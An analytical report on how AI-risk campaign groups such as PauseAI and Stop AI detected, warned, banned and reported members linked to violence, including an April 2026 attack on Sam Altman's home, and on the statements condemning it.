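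A second check makes it more likely that a flagged person is dangerous. Suppose another forum screens the same 10,000 people just as accurately, and the two screens' mistakes are unrelated. About 26 people would be flagged by both screens, each with a 3% chance of being dangerous. But the chance that at least one screen misses the dangerous member would be 19%, compared with 10% for a single screen. Real mistakes would also overlap, because the same dark joke would alarm both sets of moderators.

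The second check is relevant here because PauseAI and Stop AI both noticed Moreno-Gama within a few months, and there is no sign that either knew about the other's contact with him. Two odd remarks would have given somebody more reason to talk to him than one, but still not a good reason to call the police. The groups could share such information in future, but most of the people they named would be harmless, and campaigners object when intelligence centers share names this way.

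Large platforms make mistakes on a far bigger scale. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* describes how Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 accounts because its automated system mistook spreadsheets, chessboards and other harmless images for prohibited material. Discord blamed a bug. A campaign group that relied on software to spot violent members would need someone to check the results and hear appeals.

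### Warnings and bans

Stop AI says Moreno-Gama joined its public forum, introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" It says someone answered with a firm "yes" and he then stopped all activity on the forum, several months before the attack. Andy Mills's podcast team, which found him through anonymous posts there, said those posts raised the possibility of violence. He may have written more than the one question, or Mills's team and Stop AI may be describing the same messages differently.

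Duffy dates the question to early 2026, which would put it after PauseAI's warning. The warning may have prompted the questioner to find out whether Stop AI would be more permissive. He was still posting on PauseAI's server in the weeks before the attack. If the warning affected him at all, he may only have learned what not to write there.

A warning works well on people who are careless or showing off, and it shows everyone else on the forum where the limit is. But someone seriously considering violence can discuss it elsewhere. Stop AI's "yes" enforced its rule and ended the conversation, whereas Mills's team asked him to talk and got a long interview. Forum volunteers are not interviewers, and most people who ask such a question probably just want to argue about airstrikes on data centers. Still, it would have taken a moderator almost no effort to message him privately and ask why he wanted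 to know.

PauseAI banned him only after news of the attack, when a ban could reassure other members but was too late to prevent anything. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was standard for banned users, until colleagues realized that investigators might need them. They were right to stop, because deletion would have looked like a cover-up and destroyed the best evidence for PauseAI's claim that he never explicitly called for violence there. It is unclear how many messages had already been deleted.

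The same problem could come up again. PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* requires whoever handles a concern to keep a confidential written record, using the person's own words where possible. It also requires moderators to promptly remove content that poses a safeguarding risk, but it has no instruction to save a copy first, which would be easy to add.

Discord also banned Moreno-Gama, for what it called "off-platform behavior", according to Lozano and Oyekanmi. PauseAI can remove someone from its own server, but Discord's *Community Guidelines* let the company close accounts, shut down whole servers and report users to the police. The company can also consider what users do elsewhere. In this case, it too acted after the arrest.

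### Expelling members

Stop AI had strong grounds for expelling Kirchner, one of its founders, in November 2025, after he allegedly beat its leader and said he was finished with nonviolence. Expulsion kept him away from the group's money and from the man he had allegedly hurt. It also showed the remaining members that the nonviolence rule applied even to founders.

Elmore had already "kicked out" Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter from her organization for wanting to break the law. They then founded Stop AI and blocked doors. Her decision kept the organization within the law, as intended, but it did not reduce the number of blockades, and she lost whatever influence she had over the two men.

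Stop AI has been less consistent about Reichstadter. In April 2026 it said it had removed both co-founders after they made "provocative statements regarding violence". Reichstadter's best-known remark of this kind, about AI developers getting a bullet through the head, dates from September 2024, and he stayed in the group until the following August. If that remark was a reason for removing him, the group took 11 months to act on it. He later spoke at the group's press conference on the steps of City Hall before Wynd Kaufmyn's trial, and Gazetteer SF described him as currently affiliated with the group. Stop AI couldn't have barred him from the steps, but it could have chosen not to let him speak.

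The worst risk of expulsion is that it cuts someone off from the last people who would urge restraint. Within a week, Kirchner lost his place in the group he had helped to found, and several of his friends reported him to the police. Members of Stop AI seem to have understood the danger. They stayed in contact with him until the night before he disappeared, and they told him in their public statement that they cared about him.

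That statement drew criticism on a forum that reprinted it alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. One reader objected that it ended with the slogan "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win", on a day when hundreds of people feared that the group's co-founder might attack them. The reader also thought the group should have made clear that his work on AI "in any capacity has to be over". The complaint about the slogan is fair. But a group can permanently bar someone from its events, funds and public roles while one of its members keeps phoning him. That contact matters because friends and relatives often know what a lone attacker intends, as *Bombing Alone* found, and they are much less likely to learn it once they stop talking to him.

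Nobody knows whether expulsion made Kirchner more or less dangerous. He had also allegedly committed an assault and had a court hearing on the morning he vanished, so he might have left anyway. Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer*, a Swedish summary of a Wall Street Journal report from July 2026, said his whereabouts were still unknown. No one has linked him to an attack.

A group that has to expel a distressed member could ask one person he trusts, other than the alleged victim, to stay in touch with him. That person should not promise to keep everything secret. PauseAI already tells its chapter leaders not to promise absolute confidentiality, because they may have to tell others about a risk of serious harm.

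### Telling the police and likely targets

Protesters who sign PauseAI's pledge must report threatening behavior to organizers or the police immediately. All other reports go through one person, PauseAI's Designated Safeguarding Contact. Moderators must bring concerns to this contact, who decides whether to involve the police. If there is a risk of serious harm, the contact can do so without the consent of the person who reported the concern. PauseAI lists "referral to authorities where appropriate" as the last of seven possible responses, after a permanent ban, but doesn't define "appropriate". The contact must therefore make much the same judgment as the Anthropic and OpenAI staff who decide which chats to report.

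A report is most useful when members know something that outsiders don't, as Stop AI's members did about Kirchner. Warning the likely target is better than calling only the police, because a company can lock its doors even if nobody has committed a crime. Stop AI warned several companies, including ones that Kirchner had not protested against as persistently as OpenAI, which was sensible because nobody knew where he was.

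The groups had much less to report about Moreno-Gama, and there is no sign that either contacted the police about him before April 10. If PauseAI had called in December, it could have offered only one ambiguous sentence from a user who called himself "Butlerian Jihadist". Officers would probably have done nothing, and that sentence would not have justified doing much.

Reports to the police can also endanger the person reported. San Francisco police warned that Kirchner might be armed and dangerous, although his friends did not believe he had a weapon. An officer who expects a gunman may shoot someone who is only reaching for a phone. Callers can reduce this danger by separating what they saw or heard from what they fear, and by saying that the person may be in distress. If members thought every bleak remark went to the police, some would stop confiding in anyone, and the group would lose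 its best source of warnings.

### The condemnations of April 2026

The three main organizations that campaign against superintelligence in the United States all condemned the attack on Altman's home within about two days. Common Dreams (2026) published Stop AI's first statement on April 10, the day of the attack. The Future of Life Institute issued a statement the same day, and PauseAI had published one by April 12.

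| Group | On the attack | On the suspect | What else it said |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Condemned it and "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment" | Described his messages, the warning and the ban | Accused some commentators of using the attack to discredit peaceful campaigners |
| Stop AI | Did not "condone any violence whatsoever" | First said that, to its knowledge, he had never been associated with the group; four days later described his visit to its forum | Hoped that the industry would stop developing its most advanced AI |
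| Future of Life Institute | Called it "despicable" and "utterly indefensible" | Urged the authorities to hold whoever was responsible accountable "to the fullest extent of the law" | Nothing about its own campaign |

The Institute's statement is the most straightforward and the only one of the three to call for prosecution. It was also the easiest to write, since nobody has reported any contact between the Institute and the suspect. PauseAI's statement is the most useful because it gives facts that reporters and investigators could check and invites their questions. Much of the rest of it defends PauseAI and its cause. A group under suspicion has good reason to defend itself, but readers who already distrust PauseAI may see this defense as an attempt to change the subject.

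On April 10, Stop AI said that the incident had not involved anyone "who has ever been associated with our group", but on April 14 it acknowledged that he had joined its forum. It had qualified the denial with "to the best of our knowledge", and asking one question on a public forum hardly makes someone an associate. But his name and aliases were still emerging that weekend, and Stop AI could have said instead that it was checking its records. The group had more to lose than the others from a careless statement because reporters were already mentioning Kirchner. Valerie Sizemore, one of its leaders, told Goldman that some members were anxious about being too closely associated with the attack.

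### Whether disavowal is cheap

The statements are weak evidence of what members believe, because a group that secretly welcomed the attack would have condemned it too. Actions that hurt a group's interests are better evidence. Elmore parted with two of the movement's most committed activists in 2024 because they wanted to chain doors, a far milder tactic than arson. Stop AI reported its co-founder and announced that he might be dangerous just before several members were due in court.

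Some acts of enforcement demand little of the groups. PauseAI's warning to Moreno-Gama took a moderator a minute or two, and Stop AI had little choice about expelling a man accused of beating its leader. The timing of the groups' replies to Moreno-Gama is better evidence of their sincerity. PauseAI warned him four months before the attack, when he was an obscure user and no reporter was paying attention. Stop AI answered his question some weeks later under the same conditions, so neither group could have expected good publicity. Most of this comes from the groups' own accounts, though Mills's team independently found the posts on Stop AI's forum.

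Weiss-Blatt objects to the extinction warnings themselves, so no amount of enforcement would satisfy her. She told Goldman that the warning signs "were there all along", citing the OpenAI lockdown as one, and asked how long "the people fueling AI panic" expect to avoid responsibility. She accepts that Elmore never advocates violence but says that Elmore keeps "raising the stakes about doom". Nobody has shown that extinction warnings radicalize people, but if they do, a group could ban every violent member and still do harm.

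Condemnation can also discourage the next attacker. Someone who hopes an attack will inspire campaigners to follow may reconsider if those campaigners all call the last attack despicable. Mowshowitz wants campaigners to go further and refuse to tolerate anyone who supports violence.

But much of the praise for the attack came from people who belong to no campaign. Mowshowitz was most scared by an Instagram comment section where ordinary users with no apparent interest in extinction risk cheered the attack on. PauseAI can't warn or ban these people, and few of them will read its statement.

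### Support for distressed members and changes since April

Since the attack, the groups have mostly promised to continue as before. PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, feared more violence and "much darker movements", but told Duffy that the response would be to "double down" on peaceful, lawful advocacy. In its statement, PauseAI promised to keep its spaces moderated and its standards clear, but announced no new rule.

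PauseAI's code of conduct, with the seven possible responses, was already on its website in March 2026. The safeguarding protocol is undated, so it is unclear whether PauseAI wrote it before or after the attack. Under the protocol, signs of distress, fear or sudden changes in behavior are reasons to raise a concern, even if a member isn't certain. The safeguarding contact can refer people to crisis lines and medical services and is supposed to check on them later. Organizers must also set aside a quiet space at events.

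These measures are sensible, and if Stop AI had had a similar system, somebody who noticed Kirchner's depression could have used it. They would probably have helped Moreno-Gama less, since his parents say they were already trying to get him treatment. Moderators who saw a message from him every three weeks also had little chance of spotting a sudden change.

PauseAI designed its safeguarding protocol mainly to protect minors and people who suffer harassment or abuse within the community. Its general wording about risk to "the wider community" covers a member who talks about attacking an outsider, but the protocol has no specific procedure for that case. Organizers must be familiar with the protocol before they run an event, though it describes no training course. PauseAI also promises that an independent outside person will receive complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders,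 but lists that person as "to be confirmed".

Stop AI has changed its leadership more than its published rules. Matthew Hall was its leader when Kirchner allegedly attacked him, and by April 2026 Sizemore was one of five co-leaders. Sharing authority among five people makes it harder for an angry member to get his way by frightening one of them, although the group has not given this as its reason for the change. It does not appear to have published a procedure for helping members in distress.
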